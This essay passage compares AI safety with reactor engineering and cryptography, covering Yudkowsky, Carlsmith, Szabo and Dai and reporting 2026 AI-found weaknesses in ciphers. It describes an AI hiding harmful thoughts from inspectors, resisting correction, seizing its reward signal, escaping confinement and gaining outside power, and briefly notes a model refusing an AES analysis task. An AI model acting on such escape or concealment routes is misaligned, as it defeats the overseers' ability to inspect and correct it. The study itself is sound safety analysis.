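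A reactor is prompt critical when its prompt neutrons can keep the reaction going without the delayed ones. This happens when k exceeds 1 by about the share of neutrons that are delayed. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives the example of a reactor with a k of 1.012 and a generation time of 60 millionths of a second. Ignoring the delayed neutrons, its power grows sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500 million-fold in a tenth. A real reactor would overheat or break apart long before that. Fermi's pile had gone less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical. Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, thought the delayed neutrons gave a sufficient margin of safety and let Fermi build the pile in the middle of the city.

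The threat in this analogy is a process that moves too fast for its operators to control. This can happen without an adversary, if the operators misjudge how close the pile is to the threshold or how fast the reaction will grow beyond it. The pile is therefore a reliability analogy, like the bridge, although the same chapter also contains remarks that belong with the security analogies.

Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI able to improve itself very quickly might choose a slower path that people could manage. If its Friendliness failed, it might instead improve as fast as it could, which he compared to going prompt critical. The comparison is inexact because the AI's own goals would hold it back, whereas physics holds back the neutrons in a reactor regardless of what anyone wants.

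### What Fermi knew and what he measured

Yudkowsky argued that because an AI might make a sudden leap that its operators could not keep up with, they had to understand it before they started it. He wrote that the techniques of Friendly AI would take years to develop and had to exist before the first general AI did. They also had to work even if the operators had no power to monitor, rewrite or overpower the AI against its will.

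Yudkowsky wanted the kind of knowledge that lets an engineer promise that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons. The engineer only has to predict the strength of a bridge designed to be predictable, not of every possible bridge, and does not need to know the exact weight at which it would collapse. An alchemist, by contrast, could not explain why his chemicals should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would assemble an AI from methods that happened to work, without deeply understanding the whole, and would believe on equally weak grounds that it was friendly.

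The story of the pile supports this remedy less than it seems to, because the physicists' theory was rather inaccurate. According to the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height the most cautious estimates called for. Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had underestimated k for the materials by 0.003 or 0.004, which is about half the distance from critical to prompt critical.

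The pile was planned as a rough sphere but was finished without its top. Neutron leakage is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the radius. Fermi's figures imply that the full sphere, if the missing layers had been as good as the rest, would have had a k of roughly 1.009 with its rods out, which is beyond prompt critical.

The physicists knew where to stop because they took measurements as they built. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The reading rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54. In theory it would become infinite at the critical point, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading to get a number that would fall to zero there. This number was 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54, and a straight line through these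 points reaches zero just before layer 56. A line through the values for layers 36 and 45 (149 and 70) reaches zero at about layer 53, so a builder who relied on the earlier readings would have stopped too soon.

Fermi recalled that his team had also practised, building and testing thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction. On the day, the pile had three sets of control rods, one automatic and another hanging from a rope that Walter Zinn stood ready to release. A "liquid control squad" waited to flood the pile with a cadmium solution if the rods failed. Any single cadmium strip could stop the reaction.

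The pile is evidence that people can succeed on a first attempt without a complete theory, provided that they have a good deal of partial theory and a control that keeps working. The physicists crossed a dangerous threshold safely, for the first time in history, by working in small steps and using instruments to make up for an inaccurate theory. This supports people who expect to make AI safe through careful experiments, but the steps worked because the physicists knew what to measure and what value it would have at the threshold. The small piles also obeyed the same physics as the large one, and a cadmium rod absorbs neutrons just as well after a pile has become critical. AI researchers in 2006 had no quantity like k to measure, and Yudkowsky expected an AI past its threshold to be able to resist correction.

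Safety also depends on who makes the attempt. Uranium was scarce and the pile was a secret government project, whereas the raw materials for AI were already in wristwatches and dishwashers. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine that uranium just short of a critical mass had been powering cars and ships all over the world before anyone thought of a chain reaction. In that world, Fermi's precautions would not have protected anyone from a less careful person with the same materials.

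Instruments are of little use if people don't believe the readings. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares used the Chernobyl reactor and the *Titanic* to illustrate how people ignore the risk of catastrophe. They argued that people find an unthinkable disaster hard to believe in "even after it has begun". Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a critique from the University of Texas, quotes this passage and discusses why people underestimate such threats, but finds that the book's main argument depends on too many contingencies.

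### From "nonrecoverable errors" to the "first try"

The single-attempt claim is older than the reactor analogy. In 2001 it was one of Yudkowsky's conservative assumptions, meant for designers who could not count on switching off a faulty first version: "Zero nonrecoverable errors necessary in first version to reach transhumanity." The assumption rules out only nonrecoverable errors, so it allows any number of mistakes that the AI or its programmers can still correct, and Yudkowsky's design at the time depended on such corrections. Like a design load in engineering, the assumption was a condition the design had to withstand and did not have to be a forecast.

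By 2006, Yudkowsky had made the need to succeed at the first attempt part of a forecast. He described a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first passes some threshold of intelligence. People would then need to succeed only once, in one place, but "someone must get Friendly AI right on the first try", before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. The 2001 table was about errors that nobody could undo. The chapter added a race, which meant that a careful project could also fail by being late, even if its own AI had no faults.

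Yudkowsky thought that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, although he declined to give narrow confidence intervals. If AI improved slowly instead, he expected that people could switch to making sure that most AIs were Friendly. He worried more about planning for slow progress, because such a plan would fail catastrophically if there was a first mover. Succeeding once would also not be enough if some later AI could destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones. He wrote that people would then be doomed, just as someone who keeps dealing from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

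A decade later, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) used this claim to limit the comparison with computer security. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, they held that AI safety could borrow ideas from security experts, and that failures of narrow AI, which does one kind of task, were about as serious as security failures, but they put failures of general AI in a different class.

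### A million changes in a row

An AI that improves itself would have to succeed many times within its single attempt. Yudkowsky and colleagues remarked in 2010 that it might need to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without any of them being catastrophic. They did not estimate the risk of each change, but the calculation is simple. If each change has a probability p of causing disaster, and the failures are independent, the chance of surviving n changes is

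(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

For a million changes, this gives:

| Chance of disaster per change | Chance of surviving all the changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in a million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Even if an AI ran only a one-in-a-million risk of disaster each time it acted, a million such actions would more likely than not end in disaster. Testing would not come close to verifying the failure rate in the last row, because a tester would need to try about a hundred million changes to have a reasonable chance of seeing even one failure.

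In 2006 Yudkowsky had suggested a way to meet this need, modelled on how engineers verify computer chips. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers have a computer check a formal proof that the design is correct. People choose the main steps, one program fills in the details and a simpler one verifies them. A proof of ten billion steps is then as reliable as a proof of ten. He hoped that an AI could check changes to its own code in a similar way. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that because the way a chip runs code is almost perfectly predictable, it might be possible to guarantee what an AI will try to do, though not that it will succeed.

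Proof helps because it makes the failures dependent on one another. If the checking method is sound, all million changes are safe, so the chance of survival is at least the chance that the method is sound, however many changes there are. If the method is unsound, any change may be disastrous. But even with a sound method, a mistake in what it sets out to prove would affect every change. For example, a perfect proof that an AI will keep its goals does not make the AI safe if those goals are wrong.

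The odds also change if people can repair some of the errors. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, but someone notices and reverses 99 of every 100 bad changes in time. The risk of disaster falls to one in a hundred million per change, and the chance of surviving all million changes rises from 37 to 99 percent. The difficulty of succeeding at the first attempt therefore depends heavily on how many errors cannot be repaired.

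### Practice on weaker systems

The main objection to the single-attempt claim is that people will have made many attempts before they build an AI that could put them out of power. They can repair weaker AIs and learn from their failures, as Fermi's team learned from its thirty small piles. Those who expect AI to improve in small steps add that there will be many general systems to learn from before any of them is stronger than the rest of humanity.

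Yudkowsky replied in the 2006 chapter that programmers can repair an AI only while they are cleverer than it is. During development, they can change its code without its consent. Once it is smarter than they are, it may resist, and it would probably win. From then on, people have to rely on the goals they have already given it. He used a story about a program trained to recognise tanks to discuss whether lessons from testing at the earlier stage would still hold.

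In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated several ideas that people tend to run together. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the drinker would learn nothing useful from finding that it was poisoned, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. The finality of a failure is therefore a reason for alarm only if there is some reason to think the failure fairly probable. Carlsmith also pointed out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. They could also learn from lesser failures of AI, for example by catching a system trying to take over.

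He thinks the remaining part of the claim is the worry that practice with AI will not teach people enough, perhaps because the AIs will work against attempts to study them. I think this is the right way to divide the question, because the finality of the failure follows from the definition of an existential catastrophe, and only the claim about practice needs evidence.

Carlsmith placed the first critical try at the moment when AI first has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. In Yudkowsky's first-mover case, a single AI has this power. Carlsmith thought that people might prevent that case by keeping power spread widely enough, and that they should try to. He found it harder to see how they could avoid a situation in which many AIs would have this power if they coordinated, because people may need some powerful AIs to keep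 others in check. He considered it likely that some group of AIs would eventually be in this position if development continued unabated.

He added that people would not necessarily know when the critical try was happening. Fermi, by contrast, knew to within one layer of the pile when his reactor would sustain a chain reaction, so he could padlock the control rods and wait until morning.

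## Cryptography and secure computing as the model for safety

Yudkowsky's remedies of 2001 and 2006 both made safety depend on the AI's goals. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, dismissed talk of general AI and its goals as hopelessly vague and wrote, "We can only usefully ask computer security questions." He argued that if engineers could protect software against malicious programs as well as good ciphers protect messages, it would not matter how clever a program was or what its goals were. Wei Dai, a cryptographic programmer, quoted this argument in 2012 at the start of the LessWrong post *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*.

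Modeling AI safety on cryptography has a major advantage over Yudkowsky's approach, which requires the builder of a Friendly AI to get its goals right and to know that they are right. A cipher's designer assumes from the start that the attacker is hostile and very capable, so the plan already accounts for such an attacker.

### A lock that intelligence cannot pick

Szabo's argument rests on one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do and practically impossible to undo. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, for example, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. More exactly, a function f is one-way if a computer can calculate it quickly and if, for a random x of n bits and every efficient method A,

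Pr[A, given f(x), finds some x′ with f(x′) = f(x)] < 1/n^c

for every power c, once n is large enough. A method is efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The definition covers "every efficient method." A mind running on a computer is also a method that takes some number of steps, so the definition applies to it, whatever its intelligence or goals. Cryptographers have proved that one can build a symmetric cipher, in which the sender and the receiver share one secret key, from any one-way function.

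A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and an attacker without a shortcut has to try them. At a billion billion keys a second, finding a 128-bit key would take about five trillion years on average. Each further bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. Energy also limits the search. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules at the temperature of deep space, so a conventional computer that erased a single bit for each possible 256-bit key would use about 25 billion times the energy the sun gives off in its whole lifetime. A quantum computer could search 2^n keys in roughly 2^(n/2) steps, but the user can make up for that by doubling the length of the key.

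Yudkowsky had no unit for the load on an AI's goals, so he could not say what a tenfold safety margin would mean. Cryptographers can measure a cipher's safety margin by the number of steps in the best attack. They can easily make that margin enormous, and it protects against an intelligent opponent rather than against traffic, as a bridge's margin does.

### The unproved condition

Szabo wrote "if one-way functions exist", and nobody has proved that they do. The question is related to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science that asks whether a computer can quickly find every solution it can quickly check. A computer can quickly check a proposed x′ by calculating f(x′) and comparing the result with f(x). So if P equals NP, it could also find x′ quickly, and one-way functions would not exist.

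*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that the P versus NP problem was still open in late November 2026. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, and the theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that month that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. But even that proof would not give Szabo what he needs, because it would show that some problems are hard in their worst cases, while a cipher needs a problem that is hard for nearly every key a user might pick at random.

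Well-supported conjectures about hardness can also turn out false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that this does not make P equal to NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem. But it removes an assumption on which researchers had built many other claims about what computers cannot do quickly.

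Szabo's claim also needs a stronger condition. He wrote that if one-way functions exist, nothing "classical or quantum" could break a symmetric cipher based on them. The condition has to be that some function is one-way for quantum computers too, because a function may be one-way for ordinary computers only. Multiplying primes may be such a function, since a large quantum computer could recover the primes from their product with an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994.

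He made a similar claim for public-key ciphers, which let people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but the claim depended on someone basing such a cipher on an NP-hard problem. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.) Nobody has managed to build such a cipher. A public-key cipher needs a function that is hard to undo without knowing a secret, and cryptographers have found only a handful of mathematical problems with the right structure. That structure may also help an attacker break the cipher.

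The symmetric ciphers in daily use also don't come from the theorem about one-way functions, because ciphers built that way are too slow. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001, is a fast scrambling procedure that people trust because cryptographers have attacked it for decades without breaking it. Arbital called this kind of evidence only probabilistic, and most of it comes from human attackers.

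### What a security proof promises

Cryptographers prove that systems are secure, but each proof depends on an assumption and a description of the attacker. For example, one simple cipher uses a function F_k, which takes a secret key k and turns any 128-bit number into another that looks random. To encrypt a 128-bit message m, the sender picks a random number r and sends r together with F_k(r) ⊕ m, where ⊕ flips the bits of m wherever F_k(r) has a 1. The receiver, who knows k, calculates F_k(r) and flips the same bits back.

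Suppose the attacker can have q messages of his own choice encrypted. He then names two more messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and has to say which it is. By guessing he is right half the time. The theorem is that

P(he is right) ≤ 1/2 + q/2^128 + δ.

The term q/2^128 covers the chance that the sender uses the same r twice, which would give the answer away. For a trillion messages, it is about 3 × 10^-27. The last term, δ, measures how well anyone with the attacker's resources could tell F from a table of random numbers. The proof converts any successful attack on the cipher into a way of telling F from random numbers, but it assumes rather than shows that δ is small.

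An attacker may also be able to alter messages in transit. If a bank encrypts the amount of a payment with this cipher, he can flip one bit of the encrypted amount, and the same bit will flip when the receiver decrypts it. A payment of $1 (00000001 in binary) can become a payment of $129 (10000001). He can do this without learning the key, and the theorem remains true because it covers only attackers who want to read messages. The theorem also leaves out how long the computer takes to answer, which is what gave away the forgotten master password.

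One commenter in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* used this feature of cryptography against Szabo. The field has competing formal definitions of "secure", and even after decades of work by hundreds of cryptologists, attackers have broken schemes that satisfied one of them in ways the designers did not anticipate. The commenter asked why AI goals, which people had only begun to study, should count as hopelessly vague if cryptographic security in 1980 did not. The question is fair, because cryptographers arrived at better definitions partly by seeing how earlier ones failed, and a young field may look vague because nobody has done this work yet. The analogy helps less if nobody would survive the AI failures needed to improve the definition.

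In another LessWrong discussion, Joshua Fox questioned whether the Singularity Institute's plan for a formal theory of Friendly AI was feasible, and whether simpler "heuristic" safety measures might also be worth having. Some participants took the institute to be holding out for perfect safety. In January 2013 a professional research assistant in cryptography replied that no one in that field would offer hope of perfect safety, even though cryptography is far more formal than AI. The researcher added that a theorem may give a tiny probability that a system will fail, but the proof itself may be wrong. One theorem the researcher knew of, published in a major peer-reviewed journal, turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it for his thesis.

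If there is one chance in 1,000 that a proof contains a fatal mistake, the user can't be more than about 99.9 percent sure of the system, even if the theorem puts the risk at 3 × 10^-27. Proof-checking software can now remove most of this doubt. OpenAI published its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But as Popular AI noted, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The bank in the example above could have lost the $128 even with a flawless, machine-checked proof.

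Yudkowsky also said in Fox's discussion that he wanted to keep the risks of successive rewrites from adding up to near-certain disaster, not to achieve perfection. He thought that people content with a plan they gave a 40 percent chance of working would never examine it closely enough to discover that its real chance was about zero.

Others in the discussion argued about layers of defence. One participant held that an AI is less likely to beat two layers than to beat either alone, unless their failures are perfectly correlated. Another thought perfect correlation virtually certain, since an AI cleverer than people would find a single point of failure they had never thought of. The first objected that this ascribed magical powers to the AI. A second layer helps unless an AI that has beaten the first is certain to beat the second too, but nobody had a way to estimate the chance that it would.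 Cryptographers can at least estimate the work that the best known attack requires, but no one could do the same for a layer such as a human guard whom the AI might persuade.

### Why Dai changed his mind

Dai had once held nearly the same view as Szabo. The two had studied computer science at the same university and come up with similar ideas about digital money. Soon after reading *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vernor Vinge's novel about a malevolent superintelligence called the Blight, Dai began to write Crypto++, a library of encryption code that other programmers can build into their own software. He believed it was the first general-purpose open-source library of its kind, and it became one of the most popular. A major reason he was interested in cryptography was that he wanted to make the world more secure against future entities like the Blight.

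By 2012 he had given up on this plan for two reasons. One was that defenders seemed to be losing in every field of security except cryptography. Szabo had supported his hopes for virus-safe computing with a link to a 2004 technical report on Windows XP. Dai found this strange, because eight years later malware could still easily compromise the latest operating systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, whose whole purpose is security, had contained flaws that made the computers running them vulnerable. He remarked that Friendly AI could be seen as an offensive approach to security, in which one takes over the world instead of defending a part of it.

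Dai's other reason was that nobody can define "secure" in general without referring to goals. Szabo cared especially about the security of property rights. Dai imagined himself inside an impregnable fortress, where an unfriendly AI sends him a wrong but extremely convincing philosophical argument that leads him to replace his own goals with the AI's. Nobody has broken in and he still owns everything in the fortress, but it is hard to call him secure. The AI might do the same to one of his robot servants, which would still believe it was working for him. Dai concluded that a full solution to security would be nearly the same thing as a solution to Friendliness.

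This second reason is more fundamental because better engineering would not remove it. Cryptographers avoid the problem by defining a breach narrowly, as an attacker learning something about a message or altering it unnoticed. No similarly narrow definition works for a mind, because people change their goals for good reasons as well as bad ones. A workable definition would have to allow learning but still count the AI's argument as a breach. That requires an account of what the person would want after thinking clearly, which is much of what Yudkowsky was trying to specify for Friendly AI.

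But Dai's conclusion applies only to the fully general problem of security. Keeping a program from copying itself to other machines requires no theory of goals, and would be very useful if the program were dangerous.

### Law and postconditions

Szabo answered briefly and retreated from his original claim. He now called security "among the two most important things" to study, the other being law. He described law as the work of millions of clever people over more than a thousand years, tested every day on real agents with differing values, and said that no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with it.

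A lawyer in the thread objected that law works through individuals, such as police officers, who may care little about its abstract principles, and that legislators are back doors into it. Another participant accepted that contracts and property rights help to create wealth, but pointed out that financial firms often outmanoeuvre their regulators and that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong. This participant thought civilian control of the army was a closer comparison, and that progress there seemed to owe more to changes in ideology and technology than to law. The participant added that if people could easily enforce laws on new AI systems, the situation would be fairly manageable, even if the AIs had alien and inhumane goals. Szabo felt that people were reading him carelessly and announced that he was leaving. He never explained in the thread how law could restrain a party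 stronger than its enforcers.

Szabo also suggested that people interested in an AI's goals should study postconditions, which are statements that must be true when a program finishes. He imagined a world in which software always checked postconditions and ignored the output of any program that violated one. This approach does not depend on trusting the program. A complete specification for a sorting program has two postconditions. The numbers in the output must be in ascending order, and they must be exactly the same numbers as in the input. The first is the obvious one, but a program that returns an empty list satisfies it.

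Completing the list of postconditions is much harder for a program told to run a hospital or a company. An AI that searches for the easiest way to satisfy its postconditions would find equivalents of the empty list, just as AIXI could get its reward by seizing the reward signal. So postconditions are useful where people can fully state what they want, but elsewhere Dai's second reason still applies.

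Szabo later gave short answers to three of Dai's questions. One was how likely a general AI was to arrive before specialised programs had filled all its economic niches, and he saw too little evidence to distinguish that probability from an arbitrarily low one. He declined to estimate the chance of making computers as secure as ciphers, but said this was at least a clear goal towards which people could measure progress. He was right about the goal, and Friendliness in 2012 was not comparably clear or measurable. But a measurable goal may cover only part of the danger, and Dai had the better argument on whether security questions were the only useful ones.

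### AI attacks on ciphers in 2026

Szabo's claim about ciphers has since been tested in a way that neither man could have tested it in 2012, because AI systems have become strong attackers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers had entered it in a contest run by the US standards agency NIST, and it had survived two years of expert review.

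HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could exploit it, but nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found one. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices.

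For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work of an attack fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the published code would recover a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attack still takes exponential time, so larger keys remain impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security. But longer keys would largely destroy HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) recorded that its designers withdrew it.

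AES was much more resistant. The model made the best attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster, but only on a weakened version that scrambles the message seven times instead of ten. The attack also requires the user to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) messages chosen by the attacker. According to Anthropic, the model initially refused to try, and its output gave the reason that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind.

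The results that Anthropic released on 30 November went further in theory. They concern lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which makes encryption more efficient and on which NIST had based two of its new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An internal version of Claude found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) steps for a grid of size n, where cryptographers had expected exponential time. Leaving out all constants, the difference looks like this:

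| Size n | Exponential attack (2^n steps) | Quasi-polynomial attack (n^(log₂ n) steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^100 |

Doubling n squares the attacker's work under the exponential attack, but multiplies it by at most a few hundred thousand under the other attack. The user still gains from a larger grid, but no longer gets the enormous margin for little extra effort that made Szabo's argument attractive. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that two families of these problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

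But the constants matter a great deal in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimated in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, far more than the best earlier attacks require. The standards also gain strength by adding grids of size 256 rather than by enlarging n, and the attack slows steeply as the number of grids rises. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of such systems.

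On 3 December, NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It also urged organisations to move to those standards faster, and said cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections in view of what AI can now do. NIST's confidence is a considered judgement about known attacks, and it may not cover everything the AI companies have found. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Parekh's *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (2026), reported that companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption to the authorities, although government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A few days earlier, Aaronson had written in *Every call* (2026) that it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived AI mathematicians unscathed.

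These results support the logic of Szabo's claim but make it less reassuring. No amount of intelligence can invert a function that really is one-way, but an intelligent attacker may discover that a trusted function is not one-way. The attacker's ability is irrelevant only if the assumption behind the cipher is true, and users of real ciphers do not know whether it is. They know that attackers have failed so far, which is weaker evidence of security against much more capable attackers.

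CIRG recommends familiar engineering measures. Users should choose the highest practical security level, combine ciphers that rest on different mathematics, and build systems in which they can replace a broken cipher quickly. Combining ciphers provides the kind of redundancy Littlewood and Strigini favoured, in which components are unlikely to share a weakness. Quick replacement depends on noticing the failure and having time to act. The designers of HAWK had time because nobody was using it yet. Even in cryptography, some failures are permanent, since a new cipher cannot protect encrypted messages that an enemy has already stored and may read years later.

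### The code around the cipher

Ciphers are poor evidence about ordinary software because few programs resemble them. A cipher does one job, its description fits in a short document, and its designers can leave it unchanged for years while others attack it. People broadly agree on what would count as breaking it. An operating system has millions of lines of code that change constantly, and it has to open files from strangers because its users want it to. It also has no equivalent of key length, where adding one bit doubles the work of a brute-force attack and requires little extra computation from the user.

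Events in 2026 fit Dai's first reason closely. The model that needed 60 hours and expert literature to weaken HAWK had already found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software that Anthropic had it examine, including several major cryptographic libraries, the same kind of software as Crypto++. The mathematics in the libraries was sound, but programmers had made mistakes implementing it, and an attacker who finds such a mistake does not have to try 2^128 keys.

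Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so the balance between attackers and defenders may change. Anthropic reports that, for now, the models find so many bugs that the people who confirm and fix them struggle to keep up. Programmers can also prove that a program meets its specification. This would remove many of these mistakes, but the proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, as with the cipher that let an attacker turn $1 into $129.

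Some security work is useful even if these questions remain unsettled. A commenter in Dai's thread pointed out that people who confined an AI to an isolated computer would probably read its output through a terminal program such as xterm or PuTTY. These programs were written in languages that make memory errors easy, and security researchers had neglected them. The commenter suggested strengthening them and surrounding the AI with traps, such as a fake network connection that raises an alarm when the AI tries to use it. The commenter did not think confinement would be enough on its own, but considered it an easy precaution for groups that doubted their program would ever become generally intelligent.

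## Moving from engineering to security within one argument

Some early writers used both kinds of analogy in a single argument, or even in a single table. A writer who moves from one to the other without noticing may recommend a protection against chance failures when the danger is an adversary. But the move can also be sound, because an accident may turn an AI into an adversary, and imagining an adversary may help people anticipate accidents.

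To judge these passages, one has to ask who is attacking what. There are three possibilities:

| Attacker | Target | When the attack can happen |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | The outside world, including people, laboratories and computer networks | Once the AI has harmful goals and some means of acting on them |
| An AI | Its own constraints, such as a sealed computer or a rule in its code | Once the AI would achieve more of its goals without them |
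| A human critic | A design for an AI | Before anyone builds it |

A critic's success is welcome, since it costs only the design.

### Bitflips and hidden thoughts

In one of his 2001 tables of conservative assumptions, Yudkowsky told designers to expect error-prone hardware and buggy software. In the next row, he told them to expect irregular parallel chips, or "untrusted hardware" spread across the internet. Hardware is untrusted when its owner might tamper with the programs it runs, so designers had to consider deliberate interference as well as accidental faults. In the row after that, he told them to assume that people cannot observe the AI's thoughts and know for certain that it is Friendly, and that the AI "would probably succeed in hiding unFriendly cognition if it tried".

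Within three rows of the table, the source of the trouble changes from chance to a stranger to the AI itself, which attacks one of its own constraints, the programmers' ability to read its thoughts. The table is consistent as a list of things a designer should not count on, but the remedies differ. Suppose that one in ten AIs built to some design has harmful goals, and that inspecting a harmful AI's thoughts reveals those goals 99 times in 100. After a clean inspection, the chance that the AI is harmful falls from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. If half of the harmful AIs can hide their thoughts, it falls only to about 5 percent. More inspections of the same kind will hardly lower it further, because an AI that hid its thoughts once can do so again.

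Yudkowsky made an argument that connects the engineering and security analogies. An AI will hide its thoughts only if it has a reason to, and he held that a flipped bit or a programming error could give it one by changing its goals. On this account, an accident can create an adversary, so the designer needs protection against both. He wanted a Friendly AI to help build the safeguards, so it would in effect be guarding against its own future self.

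The same change of threat occurs in his "wisdom tournament", a test in which an AI works out how it would behave with damaged faculties and false information. He suggested adding "an instinct to kill and destroy" to the handicaps. He then saw that actually running the altered AI would be "vastly unsafe", because the test would create what it was meant to rule out. Running it inside a Java sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs, would add only one small barrier.

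Yudkowsky's best idea was a "shadowself", a set of altered thoughts that the real AI would hold alongside its own. The real AI could see all of the shadowself's thoughts, but the shadowself could not see the real AI's. If the shadowself began planning to break out, the real AI would notice quickly. Yudkowsky admitted that he was not quite sure how to solve the problem, but he had noticed that his load test had become a security problem.

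### Root access and absolute power

In the same part of his 2006 chapter as the story of the Fermi pile, Yudkowsky wrote, "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security." Here the AI is attacking its own constraints. The sentence is false as a general statement. A company that pays experts to break into its network is searching for ways to defeat its own security, and this usually makes it safer because the experts report what they find. A program could also spend years guessing the 128-bit key that confines it and never succeed. The sentence is true only of a system that would use the gaps it found and is good enough at finding them.

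It makes more sense as a rule for designers. If an AI would harm people in some situation, its makers have built something that will look for that situation, which Yudkowsky compared to pointing a shotgun at one's own foot. He told programmers to assume that the AI has complete access to its own code. He argued that a design that is safe only because the AI cannot change itself is broken, even if the AI never does change itself. In reliability engineering, a fault that never causes a failure does no harm, but Yudkowsky counted faults as a security engineer does, treating a vulnerability as a flaw even if nobody has exploited it. He did not reject other precautions, but he thought none of them could be considered safe without an AI that does not want to hurt anyone.

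Yudkowsky also warned against assuming an adversary too readily. Some people thought Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its code to remove any constraint. He called this a case of the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", after the argument that the future will be full of cheesecakes the size of cities because a superintelligence could bake them. Being able to remove a constraint does not give an AI a motive to do so, he argued, just as he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder. His remark about systems that search for ways to defeat their own security therefore applies only to an AI whose goals have already gone wrong.

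Later in the chapter, the target changes to the outside world. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest way to build faster arms. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people would be in a similar position, with about 19,000 years of thinking time in each week. In his example, the AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made molecules by post, and gets someone to mix them into a primitive machine that can build better ones. He compared this to combining weak vulnerabilities in a computer system to gain root access (complete control of the system).

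An attacker might use one flaw to read a file containing an ordinary user's password, then use a second flaw to run a program from that user's account with an administrator's powers. Neither flaw gives an outsider control on its own. In a reliability analysis, several small faults rarely occur together, but an attacker combines them on purpose. Arbital quotes a real case in which companies sent emails with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. This seemed harmless until someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

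The comparison fairly describes how a capable AI with harmful goals might gain power, but physical steps are less reliable than software exploits. A plan with five steps that each work 80 percent of the time succeeds about 33 percent of the time. Yudkowsky answered that an AI whose path is blocked will choose another. With five such plans, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent if the plans fail independently and nobody reacts to the failures. But people who notice a failed attempt may make the next one much harder. Yudkowsky presented his plan only as something he could imagine.

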